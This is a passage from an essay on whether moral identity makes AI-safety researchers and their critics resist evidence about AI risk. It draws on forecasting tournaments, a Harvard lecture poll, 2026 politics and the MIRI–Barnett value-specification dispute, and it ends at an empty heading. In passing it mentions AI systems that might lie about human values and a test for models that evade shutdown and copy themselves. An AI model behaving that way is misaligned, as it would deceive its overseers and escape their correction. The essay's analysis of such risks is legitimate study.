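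Émile Torres is a philosopher who moved in these circles and turned against them. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls a colleague at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk saying in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at the time but came to agree within months, and now calls the movement a dangerous cult. This shows that an insider can change sides quickly, but the change was in Torres's moral judgement of the movement, which is different from an estimate of AI risk. Torres now has an audience of the movement's critics, and tells readers that 97 more paid subscriptions would cover the year's bills. This financial interest doesn't refute Torres's arguments, just as a safety researcher's salary doesn't refute theirs.

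### The case for calling it a religion

Critics often call these communities religious, and their evidence goes beyond the candles at Solstice. In *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, Johnson (2026) describes a movement waiting for the arrival of a "Machine God", with some members expecting disaster and others wanting to speed things up. Duncan adds that the community has its own founding texts, rituals and feuds, and that its members work at AI companies, safety institutes and the charities that fund them.

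These features could make it harder for someone to change their mind. A safety researcher may get her salary, friends, partner and sense of purpose from people who share her fear. If that fear were exaggerated, the people best placed to notice might have the most to lose by admitting it. Members also see themselves as clearer thinkers than outsiders, so they may not take outside criticism seriously.

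The comparison is weaker in other places. Dorothy Martin's followers expected a saucer to rescue them, but people who fear AI don't expect their belief to save them, since an unaligned AI would kill them along with the sceptics. People in these communities also disagree openly about how high the risk is, and a low estimate like Irpan's doesn't rule out a career in the field. If believing in the danger were a condition of membership, low estimates would probably have worse consequences for the people who hold them, though churches can tolerate disagreement too.

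If the comparison is fair, the believers' confidence is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. That doesn't show that AI is safe, because where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Suppose a reader put the risk at 10% after studying the arguments, then raised it to 20% because so many clever people in Berkeley were convinced. Her odds went from 1:9 to 1:4, so she gave their confidence a likelihood ratio of 2.25. She then reads Duncan's essay and decides that these people would have been convinced whether or not the danger was real. The ratio should therefore have been 1, and she should return to 10%. She has no reason to go lower, because the essay doesn't affect the arguments behind her original estimate.

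The same correction applies to confident optimists. If an engineer's colleagues would all think AI was safe whatever the evidence, she shouldn't treat their agreement as a sign that it is.

### How AI risk became political in 2026

In September 2026 the dispute moved from forums and podcasts into party politics. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 14 September President Trump responded on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

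Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Voters who knew nothing about AI could now tell which view went with which party.

The administration also attacked effective altruists by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Mathur, another post, on 16 September, said the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s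 pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that this cast effective altruists as the enemy.

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a week later Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". It isn't clear that he belongs to the movement. Torres calls him one of the very first effective altruists, while Scribner notes that he has never identified as one.

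Writers on the left also attacked effective altruism. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), in *The Nation*, argued that the movement had far worse faults than its fear of AI. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in the *New Republic*, accused it of giving Silicon Valley's elite an excuse to hoard wealth. So fear of AI, at least in the form effective altruists hold it, hasn't become a simple sign of belonging to the American left.

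D'Amore's experiments suggest that people moralize an issue more when their opponents are hostile, so these attacks could strengthen the tie between belief in AI risk and moral identity. A researcher who thought of AI risk as a technical question in August might feel by October that lowering her estimate would mean siding with people who had called her un-American. A Republican who was starting to worry about AI might be similarly reluctant to raise his estimate. But nobody seems to have measured either effect, and some people may have reacted by checking their views more carefully.

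Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch effective altruism, replied in October that the slogan revealed more about the administration than about the movement, and pointed to $1.4 billion in donations that should save over 340,000 lives. This is a reasonable reply to an attack on the movement's morals, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. When opponents attack both a forecast and the people who make it, defending the people can easily sound like defending the forecast.

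The surveys can't show how much this changed. Oldemburgo de Mello's headlines stop in 2024, Field published in 2025, and the podcast episodes end in March 2026. They all describe a period when fewer Americans had heard of the debate and it had less to do with party loyalty.

### Moral identity among builders and enthusiasts

People who want to speed up AI can also see their position as the only decent one. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI leads to deaths, and called the deaths AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If AI will cure diseases, he has a point that delay does harm. But a reader who accepts this language may feel like an accomplice for taking the danger of AI seriously, even if she only wants to find out how large the danger is.

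Andreessen is associated with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favours rapid AI progress. Mathur describes it as a direct rejection of "doomer" effective altruists. A group that defines itself against another has a reason to resist evidence that its opponents were right. But many people who use the label may just like the jokes, and no survey shows how many would think less of themselves if they came to believe AI was dangerous.

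Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that he first took Coxon's resignation more or less at face value. After his son looked into it, he decided that Coxon had been a "long-time AGI doomer" before joining the AI companies, and that an organised network had helped publicise his exit. He accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

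Many readers assumed that Coxon had seen something inside Anthropic that frightened him. If Goertzel is right that Coxon was already frightened when he arrived, readers can learn less from his resignation about what is going on there. But that doesn't mean his fear is mistaken. Goertzel also has a stake in this, because if Coxon is right, Goertzel has spent years working towards something that could kill everyone. He might not have looked as closely into the background of someone who left safety work for optimistic reasons.

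Other enthusiasts may have simpler motives. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thinks the risks are overblown. He has a financial reason to think so, because his company sells the chips that AI runs on, though he may also see it as a matter of right and wrong. Basu thinks Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history, which is pride more than morality. An outsider can't easily separate such motives, just as it is hard to separate Tallinn's fear from the financial interest his shares give him.

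Staff at AI companies are harder to classify, because some of them fear the technology they build. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon wrote that his colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill everyone, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has become too close to these companies to oppose them.

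An engineer who worries about AI but keeps building it may see herself as responsible because she does carefully what others would do recklessly. This self-image is easiest to keep if she thinks the risk is neither very low nor very high. If she put it at 0.1%, her caution would look like a waste of time, and at 60% she would struggle to justify building AI at all. If she needs to think of herself this way, she might resist evidence in both directions and settle on something like 10%.

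She might also believe 10% because the evidence points there. To tell the difference, an experimenter could show her one very reassuring result and one very alarming one, and ask her to rate the methods behind each. If she was protecting her self-image, she would find fault with both more readily than colleagues who started with the same estimate but saw the work as just a job.

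## Studies that measured people changing their minds about AI risk

Few studies have asked people to estimate AI risk, shown them arguments, and then asked again. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran two of them, and a third took place at a public lecture at Harvard. None measured moral identity, but all three followed the same people over time, which a survey of current members can't do.

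### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments.

The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

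Some readers thought the discussion had been too thin to change anyone's mind. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before and had a dozen other questions to discuss. Peter McCluskey, a participant on the worried side, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI advances were hype, and he had no case ready for them.

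### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more time. It set up an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the detailed results. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", in December 2025.

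The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, or others in effective altruism had recommended most of them, so this group belonged to the safety communities or had close ties to them. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

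The concerned participants and the sceptics argued on a shared forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's view. The median concerned participant put in 31 hours and the median sceptic 80. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts on it. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

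Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
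| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| People who raised their estimate | 0 | 5 |
| People who lowered it | 6 | 4 |

One more sceptic's figure rose, but only because the original contained a typing error.

The concerned median moved 5 percentage points and the sceptical median moved 0.02, but comparing percentage points is unfair to people who start near zero. The change in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) is a better measure because a given likelihood ratio shifts it by the same amount wherever a person starts.

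concerned: ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.386 + 1.099 ≈ −0.29

sceptical: ln(0.0012/0.9988) − ln(0.0010/0.9990) = −6.724 + 6.907 ≈ +0.18

The concerned group's median moved slightly further than the sceptical group's. It fell as if the concerned group had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, while the sceptical median rose as if that group had seen evidence with a ratio of 1.2.

Both moves were small compared with the distance between the groups. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were 333 times those implied by the sceptics' median at the start, and 208 times at the end. If each side had treated the other as equally reliable and met it halfway in log odds, both would have finished near 1.8%. The concerned group moved about 10% of the way to that point and the sceptics about 6%.

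Neither side was obliged to move toward the other's view, though. The two sides largely distrusted each other's analyses, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out that discussion and online comments gave participants little new evidence about what AI will do. Experts on other subjects don't often win each other over either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

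### How much the numbers can bear

With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest estimate, so one person can move it. Unlike the sceptics' median, their mean fell, taking them further from the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, so it would be fairer to say that they had no common direction than that they moved slightly towards the concerned group.

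The fall in the concerned group looks less likely to be due to chance. All six people who changed their estimates lowered them. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But the eight weeks of argument may not have caused the fall. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public had begun to pay attention to AI. Three of the six said they had become less worried because of this attention or the regulation they now expected. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, which cuts the odds to less than a third of what they were.

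Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason. So at most a few people in the concerned group changed their minds because of something a sceptic told them.

The person who went from 60% to 30% could clearly accept good news. But news that governments are paying attention is unusually easy for a worried person to accept, because it means the danger has shrunk as a result of people listening to the warnings, and nobody who gave them has to admit a mistake. Someone whose moral identity includes having seen the danger could welcome this news with pride. A harder test would use evidence that the danger had been small all along.

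People on either side who had privately changed their minds might also have been reluctant to say so, because participants explained their forecasts on a forum that the others could read. Rosenberg and colleagues hid participants' names only in the published report.

### Questions that would change their minds

The project's main purpose was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger question. The organisers mostly wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes per question on 33 of the most promising and about an hour per question on four.

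For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Together with their current estimate of catastrophe, these numbers determine what their estimate should be after a "no". The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by the end of 2030 that leading models could find effective ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

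Rosenberg and colleagues gave everyone an invented name and worked through the case of Yael, who was concerned, and Blake, who was sceptical. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a "yes" at 31.5%. A "yes" would take Yael to 30.5%, so a "no" has to take Yael to 19.4%:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

Blake would stay close to 0.2% either way. The gap between them was 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30.3 after a "yes" and shrink to about 19.2 after a "no". Combining their views gives a "yes" a probability of about 22%:

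expected gap: 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best crux should therefore narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or 5% of it. (The project's official figure, 5.35%, uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement.) Most of this would come from Yael becoming less worried if the feared abilities don't appear, rather than from Blake becoming more worried if they do.

People whose beliefs are consistent can't expect to change their estimates much, so that 5% isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon raise it to 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Similarly, if both sides expected the answer to a question to bring their estimates together, those estimates would already be closer.

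The median sceptic said that a "yes" from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and said that a "no", the likelier result, would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23%. Both responses are reasonable given what each side believes, but they mean that in most futures most people's estimates would change little.

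Some concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Five said it would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but Ume's would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that people would only run such an open test on a system they could trust, or else the test itself might end in disaster. Ume gave a "yes" only a 6% chance, so to be consistent, Ume's estimate would have to rise slightly, to about 64%, if nobody finds these dangerous abilities. This reasoning is consistent, but it leaves a sceptic with no obvious way to reassure Ume with safety tests.

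These promises may also be poor guides to what people will do. The organisers asked twice about a future in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe in that future was 37% when they had ten minutes to think, but 17% when they had an hour, which was lower than their starting estimate. Concerned participants also often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because of the attention policymakers were paying to AI.

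### Waiting for one's own side to move

For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, said that their estimates had halved. The median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster from the tournament went from 0.4% to at least 5%.

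The other side's experts had much less influence. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all. One, called Gus, explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would take some notice if the superforecasters changed their minds, but much less than if alignment researchers did.

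Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call normative and informational influence. In the first, people may defer to their social or intellectual peers. In the second, people may reason that if colleagues they trust have changed their minds by 2030, surprising new information must have come out. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely, but their data can't separate the two.

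An experiment could test whether people defer to respected colleagues or treat their changes of mind only as a sign that evidence exists. Researchers could show some participants a new piece of evidence, and show others the same evidence along with the news that respected colleagues had changed their minds because of it. If colleagues matter only as a sign of evidence, the news should make little difference, because both groups have seen the evidence. If it makes a large difference, and participants can judge the evidence well without help, deference is the better explanation.

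Even the more flattering explanation could make a group slower to change its mind. Take Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30% and saw a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, Riley would go to 15%, and if they didn't, to about 34%. If those researchers were also watching people like Riley, each group would treat the other's unchanged estimates as a reason to worry more, although neither had learned anything new about AI. Superforecasters might likewise all stay near 0.1% because the others have.

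### What the two sides already agreed on

Both sides held more qualified views than "AI is dangerous" or "AI is safe". Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

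The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Several sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming. One thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Someone with that view would lose no moral standing by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, because they already think the danger deserves serious attention.

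The groups also differed in where they put the burden of proof. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose five independent steps each have a 50% chance of going wrong. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% (0.5⁵) if catastrophe requires all five to go wrong, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go right.

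People can disagree about this without wanting a particular answer. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while concerned participants thought that past technologies were a poor guide to AI. Neither way of thinking is easy to test, so either could be used to defend an answer someone already wants. Someone who wants to keep a high estimate of the risk can insist that safety requires many things to go right, and someone who wants to keep a low one can add another thing that would have to go wrong before a disaster.

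### Who was right about the near future

The tournament's short-term questions might have shown which side deserved more trust. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The organisers report in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

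| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% probability and the superforecasters 9.7%. That favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1 per question. It would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would give about 65 to 1, because all four results follow largely from the same rapid improvement in language models.

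Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Experts were further off on some climate technology, for example, because they expected it to improve faster than it did. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

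Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how high people put the long-term risks, so the record doesn't show that worried people forecast more or less accurately than others. Thirty-eight questions over three years, many of them unrelated to AI, are a limited test of forecasts about 2100.

A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance should now expect faster progress. Whether they should also raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on why it was low. The surprise undermines an estimate that relied on AI being slow to arrive, but it matters much less if the forecaster was relying on people keeping control of powerful systems. The accuracy check scored forecasts from 2022 and didn't measure whether surprised forecasters went on to change their estimates of the risk. That would have been a good test of sceptics' openness to alarming evidence.

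### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, from Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

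*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper, and one of them was the event's speaker and the other its moderator. They asked people how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

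The audience was already very worried, and its average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

| Had heard about AI risk before | People | Went up | Stayed | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
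| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject and went up.

People who knew more changed their views less, though not necessarily because they were stubborn. An expert who has heard an argument ten times has already taken it into account, so hearing it again gives them almost no new evidence. Any study of moral identity would have to distinguish this from protecting a belief, because the people who care most about AI risk probably also know the most about it.

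Only two of the ten experts moved, both downwards. If each had been equally likely to move either way, there would have been a one in four chance of both moving down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, which is possible, but two people are far too few to support it. The experts were also self-described.

People may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The poll's answer ranges would also have hidden many smaller changes, since someone who went from 42% to 58% would have given the same answer twice. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of genuine updating, but a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not the argument was sound.

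The event mainly tested whether people would accept reasons to worry. To find out whether they accept reassurance as readily, the organisers would need a second, similar audience and an equally able speaker who thinks the risk is small. If people who see worrying about AI as part of being good changed their views as much in response to that speaker as to Soares, that would be evidence against the weak hypothesis.

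### When both sides barely move

The adversarial collaboration is mild evidence against the strong hypothesis, that the safety communities as a whole resist disconfirming evidence. If they were unusually closed-minded, their members would probably have changed their views less than the sceptics did, but they changed them at least as much. Suppose a reader gave the strong hypothesis even odds, and thought this result had a 30% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6, which lowers the probability of the hypothesis to about 38%. A larger drop would be hard to justify, because the organisers chose people who could discuss the subject well with opponents, which would have excluded campaigners who refuse to talk to sceptics.

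Safety researchers hardly changed their minds after eight weeks with some of the world's best forecasters, but the forecasters hardly changed theirs either, after more than twice as many hours. This weakens the common argument that the researchers must have been defending a moral identity because they didn't change their minds much. A critic who explains one group's behaviour by its moral commitments needs a reason to explain the other group's differently.

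The two groups' equal stubbornness is consistent with two explanations. The concerned participants may have been protecting a belief that gives their work meaning, and the superforecasters a reputation for keeping calm when others panic. Or perhaps neither group was protecting anything, and both had good reason to think they had heard little that was new.

The weak hypothesis is about differences between people who are equally sure of the danger, so comparing worried people with sceptics can't settle it. Giving the 11 concerned participants a questionnaire on moral identity wouldn't have helped much either, because in a group that small a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The 89 people at Harvard would have been enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2, and answering a couple of extra questions about moral conviction would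 have taken them less than a minute.

The cruxes make another study possible. All 22 participants have written down how far their views would move if METR or a similar group does or doesn't find those dangerous abilities by the end of 2030. Researchers could now ask a few hundred safety researchers, sceptics and AI developers to do the same in private, and measure how much each person's sense of being good depends on what they believe about AI. Once the answer is known, they should be able to see who changed their views as far as they said they would, and whether the people whose sense of being good depended most on their beliefs were the least likely to do so.

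## The public record: what AI safety researchers and forecasters revised, and what they did not

The METR question may not have an answer until 2030, but safety researchers have been publishing forecasts, theories and research plans for over twenty years, and some of these can already be compared with evidence. Nobody gave these researchers a questionnaire on moral identity first, and public statements can differ from private beliefs. Still, they are the right people to look at, and some of them had given up a lot for their beliefs.

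### Forecasts of when AI will take over research

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a detailed story of the near future in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and far surpass humans during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill everybody. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

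The year in the title was the authors' mode, the single most likely year for AI to arrive, though many readers took it for a confident prediction. The authors' medians, the dates by which they gave AI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10% has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January 2026 post in which the group complained that journalists had misreported its revisions. Part of the retreat people saw was therefore a misreading, but part of it was real.

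| Date | Forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI goes from 2028 to about 2030 | Later |
| April 2026 | His median for an automated coder goes from late 2029 to mid 2028 | Sooner |
| August 2026 | The group's timelines get slightly shorter | Sooner |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher goes from even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) to likely in 2027 (all the authors) | Sooner |

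AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the equivalent for research staff. Because the milestones differ, the sizes of the revisions aren't strictly comparable. One commenter on the update noted that the group's dates then lay between its original ones and those of late 2025, so the April revision had only partly reversed the earlier one.

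The group pushed its forecasts later when progress looked slow and brought them forward when it looked fast. The 2025 revision is more informative than the ones that followed, because it made the group's famous title, *AI 2027*, look wrong, while the others made it look right. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a more favorable 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that was a worse measure. By July, new data had raised their main figure to about 75%.

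In the November revision, the group accepted alarming news very fast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their methods had improved and that they felt somewhat more confident. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from these figures. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

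When a measurement contradicts a model this badly, either could be wrong, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure for the overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the August model, starting from 4% (odds of 1 to 24), and thought METR ten times as likely to report such a figure if it was true:

1/24 × 10 = 10/24, a probability of 29%

On those assumptions, the forecaster would still think the speed-up was probably smaller. The group evidently trusted its model less than those assumptions imply. It had some reason to, since several simple extrapolations that bypassed the full model also gave dates between mid 2027 and mid 2028. It is unknown whether the group would have dropped the model as quickly in response to a report that Anthropic hadn't sped up at all. The February grading does at least suggest that the group can accept slow results.

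Other forecasters also pushed their timelines back in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that by August AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he reported that the task length had been doubling every 135 days, faster than the 185 days of the year before but without the big jumps he had thought possible. At that rate, AI would take about eight more months to reach eight-hour tasks.

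Changing measurements explain these revisions well enough without reference to identity. But a worried person can revise a date fairly easily. If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2028, the danger remains, the warning was still right, and there is more time to act. The forecasts show that these people update on evidence about AI progress, but not how they would respond to evidence that powerful AI is safe.

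### GPT-4 and the genie

One dispute does concern safety directly. Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had spent years explaining how an AI could cause a disaster by doing exactly what it was told. In Yudkowsky's parable "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building, and the machine hurls her out.

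GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to moral questions and mostly did what people meant, even when they phrased it badly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it had before.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part is getting it to care. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never said otherwise. His point was about a problem between understanding human values and caring about them, which MIRI called value identification. Solving it means producing a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones, in a form that people can inspect and use. Barnett argued that an AI that merely understands human values might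 lie about them or keep quiet, whereas GPT-4 would describe them to anyone who asked.

The earlier texts contain evidence for both sides. In a 2016 paper Soares wrote that extracting human preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding the room because its instructions left out most of what Mickey cared about, and called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. He also said the critical work was both teaching the AI values and making it pursue them. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If he meant it, an AI that understood English years before it could control anything should have surprised him a good deal. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such language ability so early.

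But MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes and dates to 2017, had already said that working out the intended goals would not be enough, and that someone would also have to build the system to pursue them. It compared this to humans, who can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception. So MIRI did not make up the distinction between knowing values and holding them as an excuse after GPT-4.

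MIRI had described two hard problems, and GPT-4 made one of them look much easier. How much that should change an estimate of AI risk depends on how hard the other one is. Suppose a reader thought people had a 50% chance of specifying good values in time and, if they did, a 20% chance of getting an AI to care about them. Suppose GPT-4 then raises the reader's first figure to 90%.

chance of success before GPT-4: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so a 90% chance of catastrophe

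chance of success after it: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so an 82% chance of catastrophe

That halves the odds of catastrophe, and yet the reader who accepts Barnett's whole argument still sounds like a pessimist.

One reply from the MIRI side was that language models becoming central to AI was "a small update in favor" of success, but that AI arriving through deep learning at all was "a huge update against", because nobody can see how such systems work. If the reader therefore cuts the chance of getting an AI to care from 20% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe goes back up to 91%. MIRI had long preferred designs that people could understand mathematically, so the worry about opacity was sincere. But deep learning had dominated the field for about a decade by 2023, and anyone who had already counted it as bad news couldn't count it again to offset the good news from GPT-4. The reply makes sense as a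 comparison with what MIRI believed in 2008, but it doesn't explain why an estimate from 2022 should have stayed the same.

None of the replies discussed here included before-and-after numbers, so we can't tell how much MIRI's members changed their views. A later reviewer of the post called the replies defensive and suspected that people in middle age conveniently forget their previous beliefs. Another reviewer, Seth Herd, thought that Barnett's "rather confrontational and assertive tone" had probably caused the lack of progress. A year later, Barnett regretted some careless wording but hadn't changed his mind about the content either.

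Much of the thread is about who said what in 2008. People dislike being told that they have quietly changed their story, which could explain the tone on both sides even if nobody's moral identity was involved. A real disagreement also remains about whether a model that acts decently cares about anything. One commenter asked what critics knew about the inside of GPT-4 that would make them more likely to say "it doesn't care" if that was true than if it was false. It is fair to ask both the critics and Barnett's side for this kind of likelihood ratio.

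### A research plan that changed

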